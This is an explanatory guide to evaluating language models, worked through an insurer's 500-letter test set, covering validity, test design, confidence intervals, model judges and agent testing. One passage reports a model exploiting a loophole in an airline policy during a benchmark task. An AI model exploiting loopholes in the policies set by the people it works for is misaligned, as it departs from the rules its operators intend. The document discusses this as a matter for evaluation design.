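Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, shows how a test can lack it. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may be bad at reasoning.

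Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, after dropping eight that were saturated or too sensitive to formatting. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). If it measured bias, it should rank models much as the other bias tests do. Suppliers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so an improvement at launch may simply mean that the new model reasons better.

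The correlations would be weak evidence on their own, because bias benchmarks agree too poorly with one another to be a reliable standard, and general ability raises a model's score on many tests at once. Reading the questions makes the case much more convincing, and the insurer can read its letters in the same way. If most of its cancellation letters have "Cancellation" in the heading, the sorting test measures whether a model can spot that word. A simple keyword search on the letters is a quick way to check. If the search scores nearly as well as the models, either the test needs harder letters or the job doesn't need a language model. The tester can also run the models without the policy documents. If the drafts score just as well, the test isn't measuring whether a model uses the documents.

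Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks' rankings better than a shared subject did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. The insurer's assistant has to write replies to letters, so the test should make it write them, even though multiple-choice questions based on the letters would be easy to mark.

Even a well-built test supports some conclusions and not others. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as

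M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, I is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and A is everything else that must be true for the conclusion to follow. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each one, and cutting the conclusion back to what the evidence supports.

Suppose a model sorts 95% of the insurer's test letters correctly, and the insurer concludes that the model will do about as well next year. This conclusion assumes that next year's letters will resemble the test letters, the agreed outcomes are right, nobody adjusted the prompt to fit the test letters, and the live system will use the same model and settings. If the insurer launches travel insurance in March, the first assumption fails for travel letters, so the conclusion applies only to the older products.

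### How often published tests skip these steps

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well academic benchmarks measure what they claim to. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

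Nearly every paper had a weakness. Although 78.2% defined what they were measuring, almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from easily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

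The paper's example of the problem with convenient data is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. The insurer's equivalent is the folder of letters it uses to train new clerks. The letters are easy to get and already have answers, but they were chosen because they were clear, so a model's score on them may not predict how it handles unclear ones.

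These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist: define the ability, measure only that, sample representatively, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the test's validity. Several of the International Network's instructions repeat this checklist almost word for word, so the agreement between the two isn't independent support.

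### Drawing and marking the 500 letters

The insurer has 500 past letters with agreed correct outcomes. It uses 100 for tuning (trying out prompts and settings) and keeps 400 for reporting results.

The International Network suggests roughly the opposite split, with 70–80% for tuning, which would leave the insurer only 100 to 150 letters to report on. But the guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A hundred letters is plenty for improving a prompt, and the decision in January rests on the reported score, so most of the letters should go to reporting. The guide is much firmer that nobody should look at the reporting items during tuning. It also suggests setting aside two to five items for a first look by hand, which the insurer can take from its 100 tuning letters.

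A random draw from the complete log of last year's letters avoids the problem with the training folder, but it will contain very few of the letters where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 2% of letters are urgent, such as a formal complaint with a legal deadline. A random sample of 400 would include about eight. The insurer therefore draws urgent and ordinary letters separately, and puts 80 urgent and 320 ordinary ones in the reporting set. The tuning set has the same proportions.

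The raw score then no longer shows how well a model would handle a normal year's post, because urgent letters make up 20% of the test but 2% of the work. The insurer has to reweight the results to match the normal mix of letters and decide what each mistake costs. Suppose a mistake costs $5 on an ordinary letter and $500 on an urgent one, and two models each get 380 of the 400 letters right.

| | Model A | Model B |
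|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters wrong, of 320 | 4 | 16 |
| Urgent letters wrong, of 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Raw score | 95% | 95% |
| Expected error rate in a normal year | 1.6% | 5% |
| Expected cost of mistakes per letter | $2.06 | $0.75 |

For Model A, the yearly error rate is 0.98 × 1.25% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.6%. It makes a third as many mistakes as Model B, but in total they cost nearly three times as much. The $500 cost of an urgent mistake is a guess, but the insurer doesn't need a precise figure, because Model B stays cheaper as long as an urgent mistake costs more than about $61.

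The outcome in the old file may be wrong, since clerks make mistakes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two experienced clerks can therefore decide each letter separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If the third can't settle a disagreement, the insurer's rules are probably unclear, and the letter should come out of the test. The insurer should keep count of these letters, because removing them makes the test easier than the actual work.

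Evaluators should finish writing the pass criteria before the first run, or the criteria will drift towards whatever their favourite model wrote. "Helpful" and "accurate" are too vague to mark against. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) breaks such words into checks, for example whether dates and numbers match the source documents and whether the system declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. A draft cancellation letter might pass if it gives the correct end date and refund, explains what the customer must do next and promises nothing the policy excludes.

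The set also needs letters that look like cancellations but aren't, such as one from a customer who threatens to leave unless the price comes down. Without them, a model could get a perfect cancellation score by treating every complaint as a cancellation. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests the same way, with some questions that needed a search and some that didn't.

Marking errors can change a model's score by far more than the differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After a researcher fixed the errors and used a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. The insurer could make the same mistake if it failed a draft for writing "1 March" where the answer key has "01/03".

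Commey's experiment shows why each kind of task needs its own score. Replacing task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" one lowered Llama 3 8B's pass rate from 100% to 90% on extracting information and from 93.3% to 80% on answering from documents, but raised it by 13 points on following instructions. Each change was only two test cases, on a small, old model, so the figures prove little about prompts in general. But a single overall score would have shown only a drop of two cases in 50, hiding the trade-off between tasks.

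### Personal data and the supplier

Customers' letters contain names and addresses, and some mention illnesses. Blacking these out produces letters unlike anything a customer would send and may remove facts the assistant needs. A better method is to replace each name, address and policy number with an invented one, using the same replacement in the letter and the policy record. Moving all the dates in a case by the same number of weeks preserves notice periods and weekdays.

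Somebody still has to read every letter, because software that looks for names may miss "the only bakery in the village". A clerk can then decide the case again from the cleaned copy. If the outcome changes, the cleaning removed something that mattered. As long as the insurer keeps the originals, it should assume that data protection law still applies to the cleaned letters.

To avoid contamination, the insurer's contract with the supplier of a hosted model has to forbid training on the test letters and limit how long the supplier may store them. The insurer can keep the agreed outcomes and pass criteria in-house. Staff also must not paste failed letters from the reporting set into support tickets. If the supplier asks for examples, staff can send some from the tuning set.

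### Making the set outlast the models

New models arrive every few weeks, so the insurer will want to reuse its 400 letters many times. It can do so if the pass criteria describe outcomes rather than wording, because a later model may write a better reply than the clerk did. Sometimes a model will also find a better outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a test called τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, this served the customer better than the expected solution. An insurer might not want a model to exploit loopholes in its own policies, so its criteria should cover them.

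The set should also include some letters that no current model handles correctly, or models will soon pass nearly all of it and the scores will no longer show which is better. One might come from a customer with three overlapping policies and a claim that falls under two of them. The insurer should score these letters separately from the 400. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. A clerk should therefore write a reply to each letter that meets the pass criteria, to prove that the task is possible. Once models pass these letters reliably, the insurer can use them to check that a later model hasn't got worse.

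Failures in live use are a good source of new letters, but mixing them into the main score makes the current model look worse than it is. Suppose the current model and a rival each get 380 of the original 400 letters right, or 95%, but make their mistakes on different letters. The insurer then adds 40 letters that the current model got wrong. If the current model repeats its mistakes, it gets none of the 40 right, while the rival gets about 38. The current model's combined score falls to 86% and the rival's stays at 95%, although the models are equally good.

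The insurer should therefore compare models on the fixed core of 400 and use the added failures only to check whether a known fault has gone. The core also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no letter leaks, because choosing models and prompts by their scores on it favours some that scored well by luck. Scoring a fresh random batch separately each year will show whether that has happened and whether customers have started writing about different things.

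The International Network recommends three-part version numbers. For the insurer, a corrected answer would change version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, a new batch of letters would make it 1.1.0, and new policy terms that change many of the correct outcomes would make it 2.0.0. The insurer should record the test set's version number with every score. It should also save the models' drafts so that it can mark them again under corrected criteria, even after a supplier withdraws the model.

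### Whether trying the model is enough

At ten minutes a letter, two clerks need about 167 hours between them to agree the outcomes alone, and the shortlist may be out of date by the time the set is ready. Some people who build AI products think most teams should skip this work. *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, by the founder of a startup that raised money to sell evaluation tools, argues that most teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead. Normcore Tech's *Walking around the app* (2025) takes the milder view that teams should, at a minimum, check live output every day, and should test before release if they can.

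The shortlist of models is much more likely to become obsolete than the test letters. The insurer spends most of the 167 hours only once and can then test next month's models on the same set. *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025) points out that even a perfect model would need checking to see that it was solving the right problem.

Informal trials pick up things that benchmarks miss. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people, nearly all daily users of AI, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents volunteered through social media, so they may not be typical. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models and found that people vary what they ask and how they judge the answers.

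That makes one person's verdicts hard to apply to another. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge answers to programming questions on behalf of different users. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B on identical questions, they preferred one model 3% of the time for a beginner and that same model 91% of the time for an advanced user. Rewriting the questions to suit the beginner raised the 3% to 77%, while a neutral rewrite raised it only to 6%. The users were simulated, but two real clerks who spent an afternoon with the same models could easily disagree in the same way.

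A short trial is also likely to miss rare mistakes. If a clerk tries a model on one letter from each of 30 ordinary days, there is a 55% chance that none will be urgent. Model A gets a fifth of urgent letters wrong, but the clerk has only about an 11% chance of seeing even one of those mistakes.

Anthropic's experience, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, supports both sides. In spring 2026, users complained that its programming agent had become worse. At first, neither staff using the product nor the company's tests reproduced the problems, and the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. The company eventually found three causes. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. Engineers measured its effect only when they removed lines of the instructions one at a time and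 ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction, so they withdrew it.

Another cause was a lower default setting for how long the model reasons. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at that setting, but the company thought the gain in speed was worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic changed the setting back. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the company had misjudged what its users wanted.

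The critics are right that an organisation can't write good pass criteria for a system nobody has used yet, and that a test set won't reveal problems its makers never thought of. A small team using a model to tidy up its own meeting notes can probably just try it, because the people who use the notes will notice the mistakes and can easily correct them. The insurer's customers, however, may not notice a wrong cancellation date until they have an accident, so the insurer needs a test set, though it can start with a small one. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a good start, and a few clerks could collect that many by trying the assistant for a fortnight.

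## Scoring the answers and calculating the uncertainty

A model's percentage score on the insurer's 400 reporting letters is less exact than it looks, because it depends on the prompt, the letters chosen and the marker. Changing any one of these can move the score by more than the gap between two good models.

### Elicitation and settings

*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, settings and tools until a test shows the ability the tester wants to measure. If nobody tells a model that an insurer counts notice from the day a letter arrives, the model will get cancellation dates wrong even if it can count days correctly.

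The insurer can give its three candidates the same prompt or tune a prompt for each. The International Network advises testers to score every model's output in the same way, but says the purpose of the test determines whether the prompts should match. The insurer will tune the prompt for whichever model it buys, so it should tune one for each candidate and spend about the same number of hours on each. Otherwise, a model it already uses has an advantage, because staff have spent months fitting the prompt to it.

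The settings need to go on record with the score, or nobody will be able to repeat the test.

| Setting | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A general product name may point to a different model next month |
| Provider | Two companies can serve the same model with different limits on text length, or round its internal numbers more coarsely to save memory |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises both the score and the bill |
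| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how often the model picks something other than the most probable next token |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal counts as a failed letter |
| Prompt, code and marking method | A change in any of them can look like a change in the model |

A software fault at the provider can also degrade a model's answers, and an average score will rarely reveal it. The International Network suggests checking early results against published ones. The insurer's letters have no published scores, but a short run on a public benchmark would allow the same check.

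Tuning and reporting need separate letters because the prompt that scores highest out of many is likely to have been partly lucky. Suppose the tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the 100 tuning letters, each with a true success rate of 85%. If any two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the highest score will be about 3 percentage points above the true rate on average. Testing the winning prompt on letters that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

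The International Network suggests using 20–30% for reporting, which would be about 125 of the insurer's 500 letters. The insurer reports on 400 instead to get a smaller margin of error.

### The margin on a single score

Score each letter 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the model's true success rate on letters of this kind. The variance of one letter's score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

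Variances of independent letters add up, so the total over *n* letters has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The average is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error in the average, is therefore

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

For large samples, about 95% of averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A model that gets 340 of 400 letters right scores 85%, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points. With the same score on 125 letters, the margin would be about ±6.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many letters.

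The insurer drew extra urgent letters for its test, so the ±3.5 margin applies to the test's mix of letters. In a normal year, 98% of letters are ordinary, so reweighting the results to match gives the 320 ordinary letters nearly all the weight. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds, the margin grows to about ±3.8.

The formula also requires the letters to be independent. Three letters from one customer about the same burst pipe will probably succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than three unrelated letters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related observations like these. The calculation multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of letters in the same group and adds these products to the variance. If the letters in a group always get the same score, the group counts as one observation. On DROP,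 a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error about three times as large. The insurer can mostly avoid the problem by taking one letter per claim.

Published margins often don't account for such complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If so, a published margin of ±3 points should be between ±5 and ±7.5.

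Another problem is that the formula can understate the uncertainty when the test set is small. If a model gets all 80 urgent letters right, the formula gives a standard error and margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that, even with 100, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.)

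Their simplest remedy is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score, using the spread expected at each rate, whereas the usual method calculates the spread from the score itself. For a score of 80 out of 80, the interval runs from 95.4% to 100%, so the model could still be getting one urgent letter in 22 wrong. A Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same answer.

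Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, so the disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is narrower than their title suggests. For a score of 340 out of 400, the two methods differ by about 0.3 points. Since Wilson's method takes no extra work, the insurer may as well use it for each individual score.

### Comparing two models on the same letters

The insurer's present model gets 340 of the 400 letters right, and a new one gets 352. The raw scores are 85% and 88%. If two different sets of letters had produced these scores, the variance of the gap would be the sum of the two variances:

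SE = √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.12)/400] = 2.4 points.

The margin is about ±4.7 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck. But both models answered the same letters, and some letters are hard for any model. Comparing the two models' scores on each letter removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 320 | 20 |
| **Old model wrong** | 32 | 28 |

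Only the 52 letters on which the models differ affect the gap. Score a letter +1 if it got better, −1 if it got worse and 0 if nothing changed. The average is (32 − 20)/400, or 3 points, and the average of the squares is 52/400. That gives

SE = √[(52/400 − 0.03²)/400] = 1.8 points

and a margin of about ±3.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.5, so the test has still not ruled out that the models are equally good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The benefit is smaller here because the two models make fairly different mistakes.

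The insurer doesn't have to keep the old model just because the difference failed the usual significance test. If it had no opinion beforehand, these results make it about 95% likely that the new model is at least slightly better. That may be enough if switching is cheap. The case for switching is weaker when a new candidate arrives every few weeks, because among ten candidates that are no better than the old model, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one will look significantly better by luck.

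The insurer could have found out beforehand that 400 letters might be too few. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions, when each model answers once, comes down to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*²,

where *d* is the difference, *v* is the variance of the letter-by-letter differences, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With *d* = 0.03 and *v* = 0.129, the answer is roughly 1,125 letters. Miller's own example of a 3-point gap needs 969. Two separate sets would need about 2,030 letters each.

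With 400 letters, the insurer has about a 39% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. The smallest gain it can detect with 80% power is about 5 points. Collecting another 725 letters would take two clerks about 240 hours at the earlier rate, so the insurer might reasonably decide to ignore gains below 5 points.

The statistical methods are old and easy to apply with software. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that reads the output of common testing tools and handles paired and clustered results.

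### Running each letter more than once

The same model can draft a good reply to a letter and, an hour later, a bad reply to the same letter. The International Network warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of test questions and a part from the model's inconsistency on each question. Suppose the old model gets 80% of the letters right every time, gets 10% wrong every time, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10%. Its average score is 85%. The variance between letters is 0.1025 and the variance within letters is 0.025. They add up to 0.1275, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for *p* = 0.85.

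Running every letter *K* times and averaging the results divides only the inconsistency by *K*. Three runs would reduce the insurer's margin on the old model from ±3.5 to about ±3.3 points. The three drafts for each letter are a cluster, so treating the 1,200 drafts as 1,200 separate letters would give an incorrect margin of ±2.0.

Repeated runs help more in a comparison because pairing has already removed much of the variation between letters. If the new model also has an even chance of being right on a tenth of the letters, running each model three times would cut the number of letters needed to detect a 3-point gain from about 1,125 to about 835. The extra runs use more tokens, but these usually cost less than clerks' hours.

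Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores with fewer runs, unless the live system will also use the lower setting. For example, a model might face true-or-false questions on which its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either setting, so lowering the temperature doesn't help. Further runs can reduce the total only at the original temperature, where the model's answers vary from run to run.

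Averaging the scores is right for drafts that a clerk will read. For an agent that acts unsupervised, the chance of succeeding every time may matter more, and it requires a different calculation.

### These letters or all such letters

A model's accuracy can mean its accuracy on these 400 letters or on all the letters customers might send. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy, and treats them as separate quantities.

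If the insurer asks only about the 400 letters, the choice of letters adds no uncertainty, and the only source left is the model's inconsistency. For the old model in the example above, this reduces the margin on a single run from ±3.5 points to about ±1.5. The gap between the two models becomes 3 ± 2.2 points, so the new model is better on these letters. For letters in general, the margin of ±3.5 still applies, and the test doesn't settle which model is better. The insurer needs generalised accuracy because it is buying a model for next year's letters.

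Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, using simulated data and 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. The formula's intervals are valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated runs narrow them, and a *generalised linear mixed model* can narrow them further. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

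A generalised linear mixed model is a statistical model, and unrelated to language models apart from the word. For the insurer it could be

log[*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = *α* + *β*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that language model *i* gets letter *j* right. The left side is the log-odds, which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number without limits. *α* is a baseline, *β*ᵢ is how much better or worse language model *i* is, and *r*ⱼ is how easy letter *j* is. The method treats the values of *r*ⱼ as random draws from a bell curve with mean zero, which is how it gets from these letters to letters in general. If *α* + *β*ᵢ is 3, the model gets a typical letter right 95% of the time. On a hard letter with *r*ⱼ = −3, its chance is 50%.

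Fitting all the language models together uses each one's results to estimate how hard every letter is. It also gives the insurer a list of the hardest letters, whose agreed outcomes are worth rechecking. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels predicted little. It also found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but that their results varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On a logic task, they were less consistent when they repeated the same question. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more than in the table score.

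The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which fits poorly if most letters are trivial and a few are impossible. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, used the method to compare models' yes-or-no answers about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper. The paired calculation is enough for two models and one run per letter, but the insurer should consider the larger method once it has several models with several runs each.

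### Letting a model do the marking

This assumes that somebody has marked the drafts correctly. A program can check the end date and the refund, but it can't easily tell whether a letter promises something the policy excludes. Three models and 400 letters make 1,200 drafts, and at three minutes each a clerk would need 60 hours to read them. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can mark them the same afternoon.

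Judges have known biases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on four sets of human judgments in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. When they swapped the order of the answers in one set of 419 pairs, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, and the MiniMax models changed theirs 12–15% of the time. Padding answers with harmless filler produced a bias rate of about 55% in the smallest judge and 13% in the MiniMax models. A judge may also favour a model related to it, so the insurer should prefer a judge from a supplier that isn't on the shortlist.

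Asking the same judge several times helps very little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Errors in the Qwen3 judges' repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 or higher. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Mixing judges from different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

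The insurer has to check the judge against its own clerks, since no judge in the study came first on all four sets. Suppose clerks grade 200 drafts and find 170 good and 30 bad. The judge passes 167 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the clerks on 94% of drafts. A judge that passed every draft would still agree with them on 85%. The insurer should therefore report both the true-pass rate (98% of good drafts) and the false-pass rate (30% of bad drafts).

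Human graders also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement we can expect from an automated judge. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the best judge reached an agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, against a human ceiling of 0.92, so it had room to improve. On another, people agreed with one another at only 0.56, and the best judge reached 0.62.

### Correcting the judge's score

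If the model's true success rate is 85%, the judge passes 98% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones:

0.98 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 87.8%.

Solving the same equation for the unknown rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate)/(true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

The corrected accuracy here is (0.878 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30) = 0.85. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 94% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. It also multiplies differences between models by 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, so a true gain of 3 points shows up as about 2.

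The correction is only as good as the two error rates. With 30 bad drafts, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-pass rate runs from 17% to 48%. That alone would put the corrected score anywhere from about 80% to 87%. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

SE² = [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*g* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*b*]/(*t* − *f*)²,

where *o* is the observed rate, *p* the corrected one, *t* the true-pass rate, *f* the false-pass rate, and *g* and *b* the numbers of good and bad drafts that clerks graded. For 400 letters and 200 separately graded drafts, the margin is about ±6.5 points. Choosing more bad drafts for the clerks to grade, as Lee and colleagues recommend in a case like this, would bring it down to about ±6.1.

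If the clerks had instead graded drafts for 200 of the test letters and the insurer had ignored the judge, the margin would have been ±4.9. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they plotted gave a more precise result than the human grades alone, even with an unlimited number of machine-marked answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give a more precise result.

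*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same grades. It takes the clerks' pass rate on the drafts they graded and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's pass rates on the remaining drafts and on the graded ones. An unreliable judge gets little weight, so the estimate then depends mostly on the clerks' grades. If the clerks grade a random 200 of the 400 drafts and the judge marks all 400, the margin is about ±4.2. With thousands more machine-marked drafts, it would approach ±3.3. For a test of only 400 drafts, a judge of this quality saves less of the clerks' time than its speed suggests. It is more useful for trying out prompts and finding drafts that a person should read.

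Comparing models adds another risk, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Suppose the new model writes more persuasively, and the judge passes 45% of its bad drafts, compared with 30% of the old model's. If both models are right 85% of the time, correcting both scores with the old model's error rates puts the new one at 88.3%, a false gain of 3.3 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference with separate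 human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

Lee and colleagues argue for their method because it still works when the share of good drafts differs between the hand-graded set and the test set, a difference that biases prediction-powered inference. Their method requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and Fiedler's example shows that these rates may change when the model does. The insurer can meet both methods' conditions by having clerks grade a random sample of each candidate's drafts on the test letters. If the judge is nearly as likely to pass bad drafts as good ones, no correction will make its score useful, and the clerks should grade the drafts instead.

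### When the judge changes

Suppose the judge's supplier releases a stricter version that still passes 98% of good drafts but only 15% of bad ones. The same drafts now score 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 85.6%, down from 87.8%, even though the model has not changed. If the insurer switched judges while also trying the better model, whose true rate is 88%, the score would rise only from 87.8% to 88.0%, hiding nearly the whole gain.

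The new judge is better in this invented case, but a newer version isn't always better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families. After allowing for the number of tests, they found only two significant improvements, both from replacing the tiny Qwen3-1.7B with a model more than twice its size. They found no significant improvement between neighbouring MiniMax releases.

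*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three judge models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference on the larger pool was too small to be sure of. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one. Switching versions changed between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than scoring twice with the same version did.

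A change in the average score can therefore hide a worse problem. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on examples of known quality before using a new judge. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge can hardly separate good work from bad, the tester should reject it. If the new judge ranks the examples differently from the old one, by more than repeated scoring explains, the tester should keep the old judge or score everything again. If the scores have only shifted up or down, adjusting the scale may be enough.

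They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so these are a starting point. When they tried the procedure on a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it correctly showed that recalibration was needed but understated the problem. The two versions fell on different sides of the pass mark for 12.5% of the 48 test examples, but for 33% of the larger pool.

The insurer has an easier remedy, because it saved the old model's drafts. It can have the new judge mark both models' drafts and compare only scores from the same judge. It also needs clerks' grades for a sample of each model's drafts, since the new judge's error rates will differ from the old judge's.

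A supplier may also change a hosted judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and regularly having the current judge rescore some of them. The answers never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades changes by more than chance explains, the judge has changed. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

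Checking for a change by applying a 5% significance test after every new score, as is common, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1 if the judge is unchanged. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

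## Testing systems that take actions

Suppose the insurer now lets its assistant issue refunds. When a customer cancels, the assistant looks up the policy, works out the unused premium, refunds it and writes to the customer. The assistant is now an agent, and no clerk sees its mistakes before the money leaves the insurer's account.

The test has to check the payment itself, much as Anthropic would check the database for a flight-booking agent's reservation. The insurer therefore needs a copy of its policy and payment systems in which no real money moves. Each run starts from a fresh copy and passes if the ledger shows one payment of the right amount to the right account and the agent has changed nothing else.

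### What an agent's score describes

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). An agent's score therefore measures the model together with its harness, tools and budget.

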